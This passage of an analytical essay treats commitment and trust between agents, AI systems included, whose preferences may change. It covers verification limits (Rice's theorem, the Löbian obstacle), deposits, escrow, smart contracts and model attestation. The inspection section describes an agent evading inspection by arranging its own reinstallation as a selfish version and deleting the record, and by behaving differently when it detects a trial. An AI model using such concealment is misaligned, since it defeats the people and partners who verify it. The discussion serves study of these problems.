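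A developer can also train away a value that an agent wants to keep. Goal preservation wouldn't help the farmer keep his promise either, because he discounts by the same formula on day 0 and day 10. If he protects that formula, he also protects the preference reversal it produces. To keep his promise reliably, he would have to start discounting at a constant rate, which would change how he values things.

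MacIntosh also argues that a rational agent's early and later values can't conflict in certain ways. He is answering the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who objected to the view that our reasons for acting come from our present desires. Nagel said that, on this view, a person might have reason to prepare for something while foreseeing that he will have reason not to do it. MacIntosh replies that this would be a problem only if the person's earlier and later desires both gave him reasons at the same time.

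Many later desires that seem to conflict with earlier ones actually come from them. Someone who wants on Friday to be in Montreal on Monday will want to board a plane on Monday, but only as a means of getting there. A person who prefers peaches and learns that they are a fruit may say that he prefers a kind of fruit, but he hasn't acquired a conflicting aim.

Cases are harder when the new values really would lead to different actions. In one, an agent revises its preferences to win help, and it no longer has to serve its old values because they required the revision. In another, biological maturation replaces a value with an incompatible one, whether or not the agent has any reason to accept the change. MacIntosh argues that the agent should serve the old value while it has it and the new one afterwards, so it never has to serve both at once. That may answer Nagel, but it does not help an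 agent that helps first if its partner promises to return the favour and then stops valuing returned favours before doing so.

### Whose preferences should count?

Strohmaier and Messerli ask how someone should choose a course of studies when it may change which career she prefers. She could go by what she wants now or by what she expects to want when she graduates. They discuss several approaches without claiming to settle the matter.

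Strotz doubted that one person at different dates has a single, neutral view of their interests. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest always controls the income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. Each brother cares about the others, but to different degrees, so the family has no single view of its interests.

He suggested letting people bind themselves, provided the binding starts a couple of years later, because they judge well between two dates when both are far away. In the farmer's case, this favours the judgement he makes on day 0, when neither the harvest nor the fair is close enough to distort it. It doesn't help with the Russian, whose disagreement with his younger self has nothing to do with which of two rewards is nearer.

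Spohn argues that the usual models of such choices leave out something important. He compares the hawkers with a second case, in which he falls for a €3,000 trip in a beautifully made travel brochure late one evening. He can resolve to book it in the morning without further thought, or he can sleep on it, with an even chance that he will no longer want to go. With the hawkers, he can resolve not to listen, or he can listen, with an even chance of changing his mind.

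The two decisions have the same structure and numbers. In each, one option preserves his present preference and the other gives it an even chance of reversing. Yet it seems sensible to sleep on the trip, because a night's sleep usually improves our judgement, and to ignore the hawkers, because a salesman's persistence doesn't. Spohn concludes that a model also needs to include whether the person thinks the later state is better or worse for making the decision.

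Cadilhac and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference about what kind of person to be. Someone who doesn't want to act on impulse has the same reason to wait in the first story and to walk past the hawkers in the second. Their solution works well for these examples but is harder to apply to the Russian, because his disagreement with his younger self may extend to what kind of person he should be. The young man thinks his older self will be corrupt, while the older man may think he was naive when he was young. Spohn accepts that people can differ about which state is superior, so the wife can't use his proposal to decide whether to believe the younger or the older man.

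Parfit's answer depends on whom she made her promise to. We normally think that people in their right mind can release others from promises made to them. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for cigarettes is different, because addiction clouds his judgement. Nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgement, so his wife can consider herself bound only if she made the promise to his earlier self, who is no longer there to release her.

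Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the older man is a different self who can't release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. Parfit mentions the objection that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too over twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. He concludes that on Parfit's view nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise.

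If a partner in a sequential exchange uses this argument to escape the agreement, the agent who acted first can reasonably reply that the partner's later self still has the benefit its earlier self obtained by promising. If the later self inherits the benefit, it is hard to see why it shouldn't inherit the debt, just as an heir who takes over an estate usually has to pay its debts.

That claim concerns what the later self owes, which the later self may not care about. MacIntosh considers whether failing to perform would at least be irrational. He generally holds that rational agents act on their present values. But in a footnote he suggests that when an agent has lost a value without a rational ground for doing so, perhaps it should still act on that value if it can, because it was the last one it held rationally. He leaves the question open. If the suggestion is right, a second agent whose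 concern for returning help is removed by retraining still has reason to return the help, although it no longer wants to.

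## Can an observer foresee the change from the agent's present reasoning?

An agent's preferences when it has to carry out an agreement depend on its state at inspection, the rule by which it changes, and the inputs it receives in between. A perfect inspection reveals the state, and it may reveal the rule too if the rule is part of the agent's code. It can't reveal later inputs, such as news, experiences or retraining, because they come from outside the agent and mostly haven't happened yet.

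Let *s*₀ be the agent's state at inspection, *x*₁ the input it receives in the first period, and *F* the rule that turns a state and an input into the next state. Then *s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, *x*₁), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, *x*₂), and so on until performance. An observer who knows *s*₀ and *F* can in principle work out what state any series of inputs would produce, but not which series will occur.

Suppose breaking its word would feel like a loss of 3 to the second agent in the sequential exchange, and this figure drops by 0.4 whenever somebody else cheats it. The agent returns help as long as the figure is above 2. It still does so after two betrayals, when the figure is 2.2, but a third lowers the figure to 1.8, and the agent then keeps the benefit without returning help. The first agent could know all this without knowing how many people will cheat its partner over the next ten months. If there is a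 one-in-ten chance of a betrayal each month, the chance of three or more in that time is about 7%. To estimate the risk, the first agent needs to know both the rule and something about the people its partner will meet.

If each betrayal lowered the figure by only 0.05, it would still be 2.5 after ten betrayals in ten months. The first agent could then be sure of this partner without predicting anything, because every possible series of betrayals leads to the same choice.

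### From closed agents to agents that others can rewrite

The easiest agent to forecast is closed and deterministic: nothing reaches it from outside, and each of its states determines the next. An observer with a copy of the agent and a fast enough computer can run the copy up to the date when the agent must perform and see what it does. The farmer who could calculate his own preference reversal was close to this case.

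No partner in an exchange is completely closed to outside input, because it receives the first agent's help. The observer can give the copy the same input. But if the partner will also respond to what the observer does later, the observer has to predict itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the problem: an agent that modelled its surroundings in every detail would need a model of itself as big as itself.

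When an observer knows an agent's rule but not its future inputs, the observer's forecast is conditional. For example, the agent that others might cheat will return the help unless three people cheat it first.

When an agent can rewrite itself, the rule it follows becomes part of its state. If nothing reaches the agent from outside, a copy will rewrite itself in the same way, so self-modification alone doesn't make the agent's future unknowable. But because the rule can change, one unexpected input can alter how the agent responds to all later ones, and an observer who has understood the current program may have to analyse it again after the agent rewrites it.

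In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) model an agent that its environment runs and can modify. The environment determines the probability of each possible next version of the agent, given all the earlier versions. A developer who retrains an AI system is part of such an environment. Retraining can replace both the agent's state and its rule, so the agent's values can change however firmly it held them. To forecast retraining, the observer would have to find out who can alter the agent and then inspect those people, whose plans may also change.

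By contrast, if an agent will reason its way to new preferences from what it already knows, the change follows from its present state and rule, so a sufficiently able observer could predict it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a change that follows entirely from an agent's present code may be hard to foresee. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program will ever break an agreement. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's structure, such as its length, which are easy to check.

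No test can always finish and correctly predict, for every program, whether it will return help. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that runs the test on its own text, keeps the benefit if the test predicts that it will return help, and returns the help if the test predicts that it won't. The test would be wrong about this program in both cases.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use this construction against automatic tests that decide whether an AI system may accept a proposed change to itself. They prove that no such test can accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that doesn't. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) constructs a similar program to defeat any general test of whether an AI model is aligned with given values.

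Randomizing the test doesn't help. If a test tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, a deterministic program can go through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more probable answer. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for an opponent to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

These results are about tests that must work for every program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. An agent that wants help has reason to make itself easy to verify. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for agents that extend themselves, drawing on an older idea called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof about it, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Duclaux and colleagues note that if the proof system is reliable, the proof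 certifies how that particular program behaves. The first agent can therefore insist on such a proof, as FairBot does.

Agreements also have deadlines, which make the observer's task easier. If performance is due within a million steps of computation, the first agent can run a copy for a million steps with given inputs. Moser and colleagues explain that the contrary program can no longer defeat this test, because it would have to run the whole test before acting and would run out of time. Unknown inputs can still make the test impractical. Ten events that may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations to try, and thirty give more than a billion.

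Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to agents that modify themselves. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property that an agent has now will survive its next modification, although it may be possible to verify one fixed system at one moment. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates of safety. I think this is too strong if it is meant to apply to each particular agent. An agent could keep improving its farming methods while a part of its code that it can't rewrite makes it return help. Gumbau Mezquita regards such protections as sacrifices, for instance of the system's generality, but the first agent doesn't need a fully general partner.

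### Can an agent vouch for its own successors?

An agent that rewrites itself might check its own changes for the observer. If it accepted a new version of itself only after proving that the version would keep the agreement, and each new version followed the same policy, the observer would need to inspect only the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this plan in 2013, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple example. A machine is allowed to take some action only after proving a certain statement. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. The machine now knows that the statement has a proof, but it can't conclude that the statement is true, because that would require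 trusting its proof system in general, which Löb's theorem prevents. So it has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows that the proof is correct.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an agent that departs from a default action only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good. The agent can't check a successor's proofs in advance because they don't exist yet. To approve a successor with the same design, it must therefore show that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same standard proof system, it can't show this, and it may have to reject even obviously safe rewrites of itself.

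Adding trust in the system as an extra axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed at some point but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent that owed help with no due date could postpone it forever by the same reasoning. A deadline would prevent this, because on the last day the agent couldn't leave the job to a later version.

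The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about successors that reason as it does, but it doesn't show that they will break the agreement. An outside observer may accept stronger axioms than the agent or check each new version separately.

The agent could also get around the obstacle by having each version use a slightly weaker proof system than the one before, so that the earlier version can vouch for the later one. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that started seven levels up could justify only seven rewrites. They see more promise in a result by Fallenstein that allows an unlimited series of rewrites when the statements concern what happens up to any given time. A promise never to keep a benefit past its due date has this form, provided a computer could in principle check each date.

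Weaver proposes that the machine act on statements that are "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting them. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't in general infer that an assertible statement is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief instead. It describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem doesn't follow in that logic.

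*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions how much such proofs would be worth. An agent must first assume some probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. A proof that a successor will return help still depends on assumptions about the inputs the successor will receive.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use probabilities in place of proofs, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their account, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means taking the act one would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation one was in. Like McClennen's resolute chooser, such an agent should return help after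 receiving it, provided the helper could foresee that it would. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

One condition is that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. This holds if the first agent judges its partner only by simulating its behaviour, but not if it insists on an exact copy of its own code. The most developed proof assumes that each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and that the agent knows how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even a proof without these restrictions would cover only changes that the agent might choose to make, not changes made by a developer.

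### What a practical inspection can miss

The formal results assume that the observer has the right program and reasons about it correctly. Leskelä gives several reasons why an inspection might fail in practice.

An agent could secretly change something in its surroundings and then make itself easy to read. For example, the second agent might arrange for somebody to reinstall an older, selfish version of it after it receives help, and then delete its record of the arrangement. The first agent would read the code and find a sincere intention to return the help. Parfit's Russian nobleman used the same method, but honestly, when he arranged in advance to give away his land. Leskelä accepts that requiring agents to disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in what two agents believe could matter.

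Agents will also have different histories and areas of expertise, so one could hide its intentions in an area the observer understands poorly, even if the observer is more capable overall.

Leskelä's other objection is that understanding how an agent reaches decisions may not be enough to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. She points out that nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next action, let alone what it will want an hour later. Understanding each part of an agent separately would not be enough either, because the agent might use a trustworthy part in an underhanded way.

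An observer can learn somewhat more about a program than the salamander comparison suggests, because it can run a copy of the program and give the copy a chance to cheat. The result is useful evidence unless the program can distinguish a trial from a real exchange. An observer that relies on an AI system's written account of its own reasoning also needs to know whether that account is accurate.

Leskelä suggests that agents could jointly build a far more capable system to inspect them all. With the cap payoffs, cooperation raises the total from 2 to 6, so inspection would be worthwhile only if it used up less than 4 per exchange. It would take fewer resources for agents to rely on each other's judgement. If A understands B because they share many components, and B trusts C from their history together, A and C may be able to deal through B.

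### How much certainty does cooperation need?

The first agent can benefit from helping even without a guarantee that the second agent will return the help. Suppose inspection shows that the second agent intends to return it, and only a harmful change could stop it from doing so. Helping is then worth more on average than the 1 the first agent gets by declining, as long as the chance of such a change is below 2/3.

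If the risk of change is 5% in each period and a changed agent doesn't change back, the chance that the intention survives *n* periods is 0.95*ⁿ*. This chance is 34.1% after 21 periods and 32.4% after 22, so helping is worth 1.02 and 0.97 on average, respectively. The first agent should therefore accept a delay of up to 21 periods. A shorter delay is better for it. After five periods, for example, helping is worth 2.32 on average.

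The agents can also divide a long exchange into parts. Suppose the second agent would take 20 periods to return all the help. If the first agent gives everything at the start, its expected payoff is 1.08. If it instead gives a quarter at a time, allows five periods for the return of each quarter, and stops after any failure, its expected payoff is 1.94, because it can lose only one quarter of the help to a change of preference. This assumes that each quarter carries a quarter of the original payoffs, and that a second agent whose preferences have changed keeps the next quarter it receives. A more calculating one would go on returning help until the last quarter, which would leave the first agent even better off.

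Repeated inspection helps if the first agent can still act on what it finds. Suppose the agents make an agreement now, the first will help in 15 periods, and the second will return the help 10 periods later. If the first agent inspects only now, the second's intention to return the help has a 27.7% chance of lasting all 25 periods. Helping is then worth 0.83 on average and declining is worth 1, so the first agent should decline. If it can inspect again just before helping, there is a 46% chance that it finds the intention intact, and helping is then worth 1.80. Otherwise it declines and gets 1. The agreement is now worth 1.37 on average, and it is worth slightly more than 1 even if the second inspection misses two thirds of the changes. In a single exchange, an inspection after the first agent has helped is too late to affect its decision.

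Repeating the same limited test can be misleading, though. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each improve an agent's test score while making the agent worse. In a version with ten tasks and a time limit, the original agent can do all ten but is too slow to pass any. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can do only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

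The 5% figure also depends on assuming that the risk is the same in every period and unrelated to the agreement. That assumption might be reasonable for changes that come from ordinary experience, but it is wrong for the farmer's preference reversal, which was certain to happen after day 8. It is also wrong when an owner would profit from replacing the second agent's program. The owner can wait until the help has arrived, so a long record without changes would be little evidence that the agreement is safe.

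If being cheated leaves the first agent with −*L* rather than the 0 assumed so far, it should help only when the chance of a harmful change is below 2/(3 + *L*). The table shows how quickly the delay it can accept shortens as *L* grows.

| Payoff if cheated | Chance of change must be below | Longest delay at 5% risk per period | Longest delay at 1% risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 21 periods | 109 periods |
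| −7 | 20% | 4 periods | 22 periods |
| −17 | 10% | 2 periods | 10 periods |
| −97 | 2% | None | 2 periods |

With a possible payoff of −97, a 5% risk is too high even for one period. Better inspection could make the agreement worthwhile if the danger lies in the second agent's own reasoning. But if the danger is that a developer will retrain the second agent, the first agent could still have to decline even if it read the code perfectly.

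## What can hold an agent to an agreement after its preferences change?

If the first agent can't rule out that the second will be retrained, it can ask for a commitment device instead of refusing every partner that has a developer. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes the second agent's later options or changes their payoffs. The second agent then either has to perform, regardless of what it prefers by then, or loses something by not performing.

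Two economists worked out the idea independently in the mid-1950s. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how someone can gain by binding himself in front of somebody else. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than that. A higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take the $16,000 or keep the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, which he hadn't read. He then kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

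Strotz studied how people bind themselves against their own later wishes. He took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he was the first theorist to trace the need for such devices to the way people discount the future, though Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people bought coal in small, expensive amounts to avoid keeping a stock at home.

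Strotz distinguished between making a commitment irrevocable and arranging a penalty for one's future self for breaking it. A penalty works only if the future self wants to avoid it.

### Deposits, reputation and punishment

Suppose the second agent in the sequential exchange leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it keeps the benefit without returning the help. Keeping the benefit is then worth 5 minus the deposit, and returning the help is still worth 3, so the deposit must exceed 2 to make returning the help the better choice. If the agent's preferences change so that keeping the benefit is worth 8 before subtracting the deposit, the deposit must exceed 5.

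A cautious first agent might ask for a deposit of 6. That would also be enough if the second agent came to care half as much about money, since the deposit would be worth only 3 to it and keeping the benefit would be worth 5 − 3 = 2. But if both changes happened, keeping the benefit would be worth 8 − 3 = 5, and the second agent would keep it. If it stopped valuing the deposit altogether, no deposit would be large enough.

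A deposit can also be too large. If there is a 5% chance that an accident will prevent the second agent from performing, a deposit of *D* leaves it with 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (5 − *D*) on average. This exceeds the 1 it gets without an agreement only if *D* is below 42.

A deposit can also protect the first agent regardless of what the second agent wants. If the third party pays the forfeited deposit to the first agent, and the first agent values it at 3 or more, the first agent loses nothing by being cheated. The deposit has to be something the first agent will still value, and the third party has to judge whether the help was returned, because the first agent might otherwise claim the deposit even after being helped.

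In repeated dealings, future cooperation can take the place of a deposit. Suppose Rose and Bill play the cap game again and again, and each will keep their cap forever once the other has done so. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value now of receiving 1 in the next round. If both keep cooperating, Rose's payoffs are worth 3/(1 − *δ*). If she keeps her cap, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good for her as keeping her cap when *δ* is 0.5 or more.

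With a discount factor of 0.9, handing over her cap is worth 30 to Rose and keeping it is worth 14, so she hands it over. If her discount factor falls to 0.4, the values become 5 and 5.67, and she keeps it. Bill's threat is the same as before, but she no longer cares enough about the rounds in which he would carry it out. A change in how much she wants the caps could have a similar effect. If cheating came to be worth 8 in a single round, her discount factor would have to be at least 0.71 for her to hand over her cap.

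Rose may also be biased towards the present and multiply the value of all future rounds by a further fraction *β*. Cooperation then requires *β* to be at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ*, which is 0.11 when *δ* is 0.9 and 0.67 when it is 0.6. Ye, Cheng and McDonald (2017) find a threshold of this kind for cartels whose members punish suspected cheating with price wars. The cartel can survive more present bias when the firms are otherwise more patient.

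The discount factor also has to account for the chance that there will be no next round. Leskelä points out that agents competing for ever higher stakes expect fewer future dealings, since one of them may eventually be able to eliminate the others. Concern for reputation then restrains them less as the temptation to break the agreement grows.

Forfeits and punishments both need some visible sign that an agent has failed to perform. Schelling's examples of agreements where failure is hard to see include an employee who agrees not to steal from stock and a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot. The buyer may have to pay according to who wins the election instead. If an agreement between farmers mentions only the day of work, a farmer who has stopped caring about his neighbour could turn up that day, work as slowly as he can, and keep his deposit.

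### Devices that work whatever the agent wants

Other devices would make the second agent perform even if it no longer cared about money, its reputation or the future.

| Device | Use in the sequential exchange | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed option | The second agent gives up its means of keeping the benefit | It finds another means |
| Automatic execution | A machine returns the help once it detects that the first agent has helped | A faulty sensor or a hidden switch |
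| Escrow | A third party holds the return and passes it on once the first agent has helped | The third party gives it back |
| Delegation | Somebody with different incentives controls the return | The second agent dismisses the delegate |
| Outside enforcement | A court takes the return from the second agent | The court can't reach it |

Schelling remarks that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. The agreement then holds even if either government changes its mind. A time lock on a bank vault works the same way, because the manager can't open the vault early even if he wants to.

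With escrow, the second agent hands over what it owes before it receives any help, so it doesn't have to do anything later. This requires something that can be handed over in advance. One of Hume's farmers could leave ten sacks of corn with a miller, but he couldn't deposit the next day's work in the same way.

Courts can enforce an agreement with or without relying on what the parties want. A court that fines people for breaking contracts relies on their wanting to keep their money, whereas one that sends officers to collect the corn they owe doesn't. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. The right is valuable because nobody would lend money to a corporation that couldn't be sued. A contractor who has nothing a court could take can't offer the same assurance.

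Delegation gives the decision to someone who wants something else. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. In Leskelä's example, a company makes a manager responsible only for staying in a market, regardless of profits. She adds that other agents must be able to see that the delegate's incentives are fixed. A delegate as complicated as its principal may be just as hard to read. The second agent could train a simple delegate for one negotiation while the first agent watched, but it might still need a more capable agent to carry out the result.

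### Inspecting the device instead of the mind

With a device of this kind, the first agent can inspect the lock, contract or custodian instead of forecasting what the second agent will want. A time lock has few states and can't learn or reconsider, so a single inspection can show how it will behave next month. The first agent must also check that the device covers the whole agreement, because a lock on one granary doesn't stop the second agent from emptying another.

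When the device includes a person or an institution, the first agent must also worry about that party's preferences. Suppose a custodian holds the second agent's return. Getting it back would raise the second agent's payoff from 3 to 5, so that agent would pay a bribe of up to 2. If keeping the benefit came to be worth 8, the agent would pay up to 5. The custodian must therefore stand to lose more by cheating than the second agent would pay, just as a deposit would have had to exceed the same amounts.

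Schelling saw this weakness in his own example, where the seller of the house could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. He suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that specialised in holding such contracts and whose business depended on never renegotiating them.

Leskelä's jointly built inspector could also act as an arbitrator that punishes agents for breaking agreements. She thinks agents with unusual preferences would more easily accept an inspector that only checks intentions. But such an inspector can't bind an agent whose intentions change afterwards, so the first agent would need one that could also hold deposits or enforce performance.

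The cause of a change in preferences affects which devices are safe. An agent that reasons its way to new preferences can look for gaps in a device, but it may have no access to the custodian or the lock. A developer that retrains the agent may also own the account that holds the deposit and the computer that runs the automatic program. A device protects the first agent against retraining only if the developer can't alter the device too.

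### Merging into one successor

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested that AI systems might avoid the problem by merging into one. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the people who run the new company still have their own aims. Two AI systems could avoid that difficulty too by building a third system and transferring everything they own to it. The new system would maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much they want each outcome.

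Suppose Rose and Bill hand both caps to a successor that gives their payoffs equal weight. It values a swap at 3, giving both caps to one of them at 2.5, and leaving things as they are at 1, so it makes the swap. It would still make the swap if Rose's weight were anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, it would give her both caps, so the agreement depends on the weights they choose.

Rose and Bill would have to verify the successor only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. If Bill later became greedier, it would make no difference because he would no longer control either cap. But the handover must be safe. If Rose transfers her cap first, Bill can keep his, which is the same problem they would face in a sequential exchange.

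Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described cases in which rational systems would refuse to merge in this way. One system wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a successor that weights the two goals equally would have a 51% chance of succeeding with paperclips and a 49% chance with staples. It would put everything into paperclips, so the staple system would refuse to merge.

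Both systems might accept an even chance of having their goal pursued, but a successor that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of the lottery's two outcomes. The systems could instead toss a coin first and build a successor with the winner's goal. The loser would then have to hand over its resources for a goal it doesn't share, which creates another commitment problem unless the toss and the transfer happen in one step that neither system can stop.

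Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two systems find a safe, and each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. The contents are worth 3, and each attempt uses a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe shut. Both systems can foresee this, so neither agrees to merge.

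Leskelä associates merging with highly transparent agents whose goals have a compact formal representation, but systems that learn in complex environments may have no such representation to average. A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that a system people can shut down and modify seemingly can't merge with one they can't control in the same way, because the merger would put the second system's resources within those people's reach. A merger protects against changes in the original agents, but anyone who could retrain the successor could change both sides of the agreement at once.

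### Contracts that run as code

Agents that want to stay separate could use a smart contract, a program that many computers run together so that no single owner can alter it. The contract can hold a deposit and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, 2023) study such contracts because people already use and attack them with large sums at stake.

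They describe two ways to assure users that a commitment will hold once it is running. One is to prove cryptographically that each step followed the rules. The other is to watch for violations and penalise them, which takes less computation but has the same weakness as a deposit, since an agent may gain more from a single violation than it loses to the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a loss of $20 million from an attack of this sort. Most contracts relied on penalties at the time, because proofs for even a small language model such as GPT-2 had a 10- to 20-fold overhead in running time.

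The computers' operators can also exploit what they see. Whoever decides the order of transactions can read the waiting ones and insert a profitable trade just before or after them. A mediator that vouches for an agent's hidden code could take a bribe to misreport it, and no single agent could prove the fraud. A smart contract also cannot detect whether a farmer has worked in his neighbour's field, so somebody has to report it, and that person might lie.

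Even the contract's permanence depends on people, because enough users acting together can reverse a transaction that was supposed to be final. In 2016, after an attacker used a bug to take about $50 million from an investment fund on the Ethereum network, the network's users adopted a new version of its records that returned the money.

### Proving which model is running

Program equilibrium assumes that the program others have read is the one that acts. Recent work tries to establish this for large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights.

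One method relies on hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that produce a signed record of the code they run. An outsider can use the record to confirm which model gave a particular answer. The hardware is already in commercial use, but *Beyond Training* reports that Google's and Amazon's main services for running models don't offer customers such records, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document an equivalent. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that customers would still have to trust the chip maker's keys and internal software.

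Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing private data such as the weights. These proofs have been very slow. Based on figures in *DiFR* (2025), proving a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. Many proofs also cover a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, and *FlashProve-Next* warns that an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof when the real model's result is slightly different. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) notes that a proof may show only that some set of private weights produces the answer, not necessarily the set the customer expects.

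Methods that need less computation are appearing. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a tag to the computation, and the tag no longer matches if anyone tampers with the computation. For the language model LLaMA 2, this added less than 1% to the provider's running time. But most methods need the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies one test that customers can run alone, which compares a service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. If the weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That might reveal that an agent has changed since the agreement, but not if the only change is in how it treats people who have already helped it.

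All these methods concern which model produced an answer. They don't show what the model will do next month, or which model its developer will install by then. They are more useful when combined with a deposit. The second agent could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights when it makes the agreement, and forfeit the deposit unless it proves that the same weights are making its decisions when it is due to perform. This would penalise retraining in between, provided the deposit matters to the developer, who decides whether to retrain. It wouldn't penalise the agent for changing its mind because of something it had read or remembered since the agreement, since its weights would be the same.

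### What binding costs

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. Suppose a farmer has arranged for a machine to harvest his neighbour's corn. The arrangement protects the neighbour if the farmer becomes selfish, but the machine will also run if hail has flattened the corn and harvesting it is no longer worthwhile.

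A device that carries out a commitment automatically can do great harm if its conditions omit something important. Leskelä discusses Soviet systems presumably designed to launch nuclear weapons on sensor readings with little human involvement, and notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches in the history of nuclear deterrence. An automatic device needs simple conditions if others are to understand it, but simple conditions are more likely to miss such details.

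Devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Leskelä expects this to be harder when commitment requires both sides to cooperate in checking each other, since the target of a threat has little reason to help. Simple automatic devices, by contrast, suit threats well because a threat may need only a trigger and a weapon, but they may be too crude for a complicated trade.

Agents may also race to commit first. Suppose Rose and Bill would normally agree to an equal swap, but each can commit to terms that give them 4 and the other 1.5. If only one commits, the other accepts, because 1.5 is better than the 1 they get without an agreement. If both commit, their terms are incompatible and they get 1 each.

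| | Bill stays open | Bill commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose stays open** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Rose commits** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Rose does better to commit as long as the chance that Bill has committed is below two thirds. If each commits with probability two thirds, neither can gain by doing anything else, and they average 2 each instead of 3. Schelling described the same danger for bargainers who send binding offers by letter and can't know what is already in the post. But being able to read the other side's commitments can also be a weakness. Schelling noted that someone known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, because the other side can't hope to deter him by committing first.

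### Terms for release

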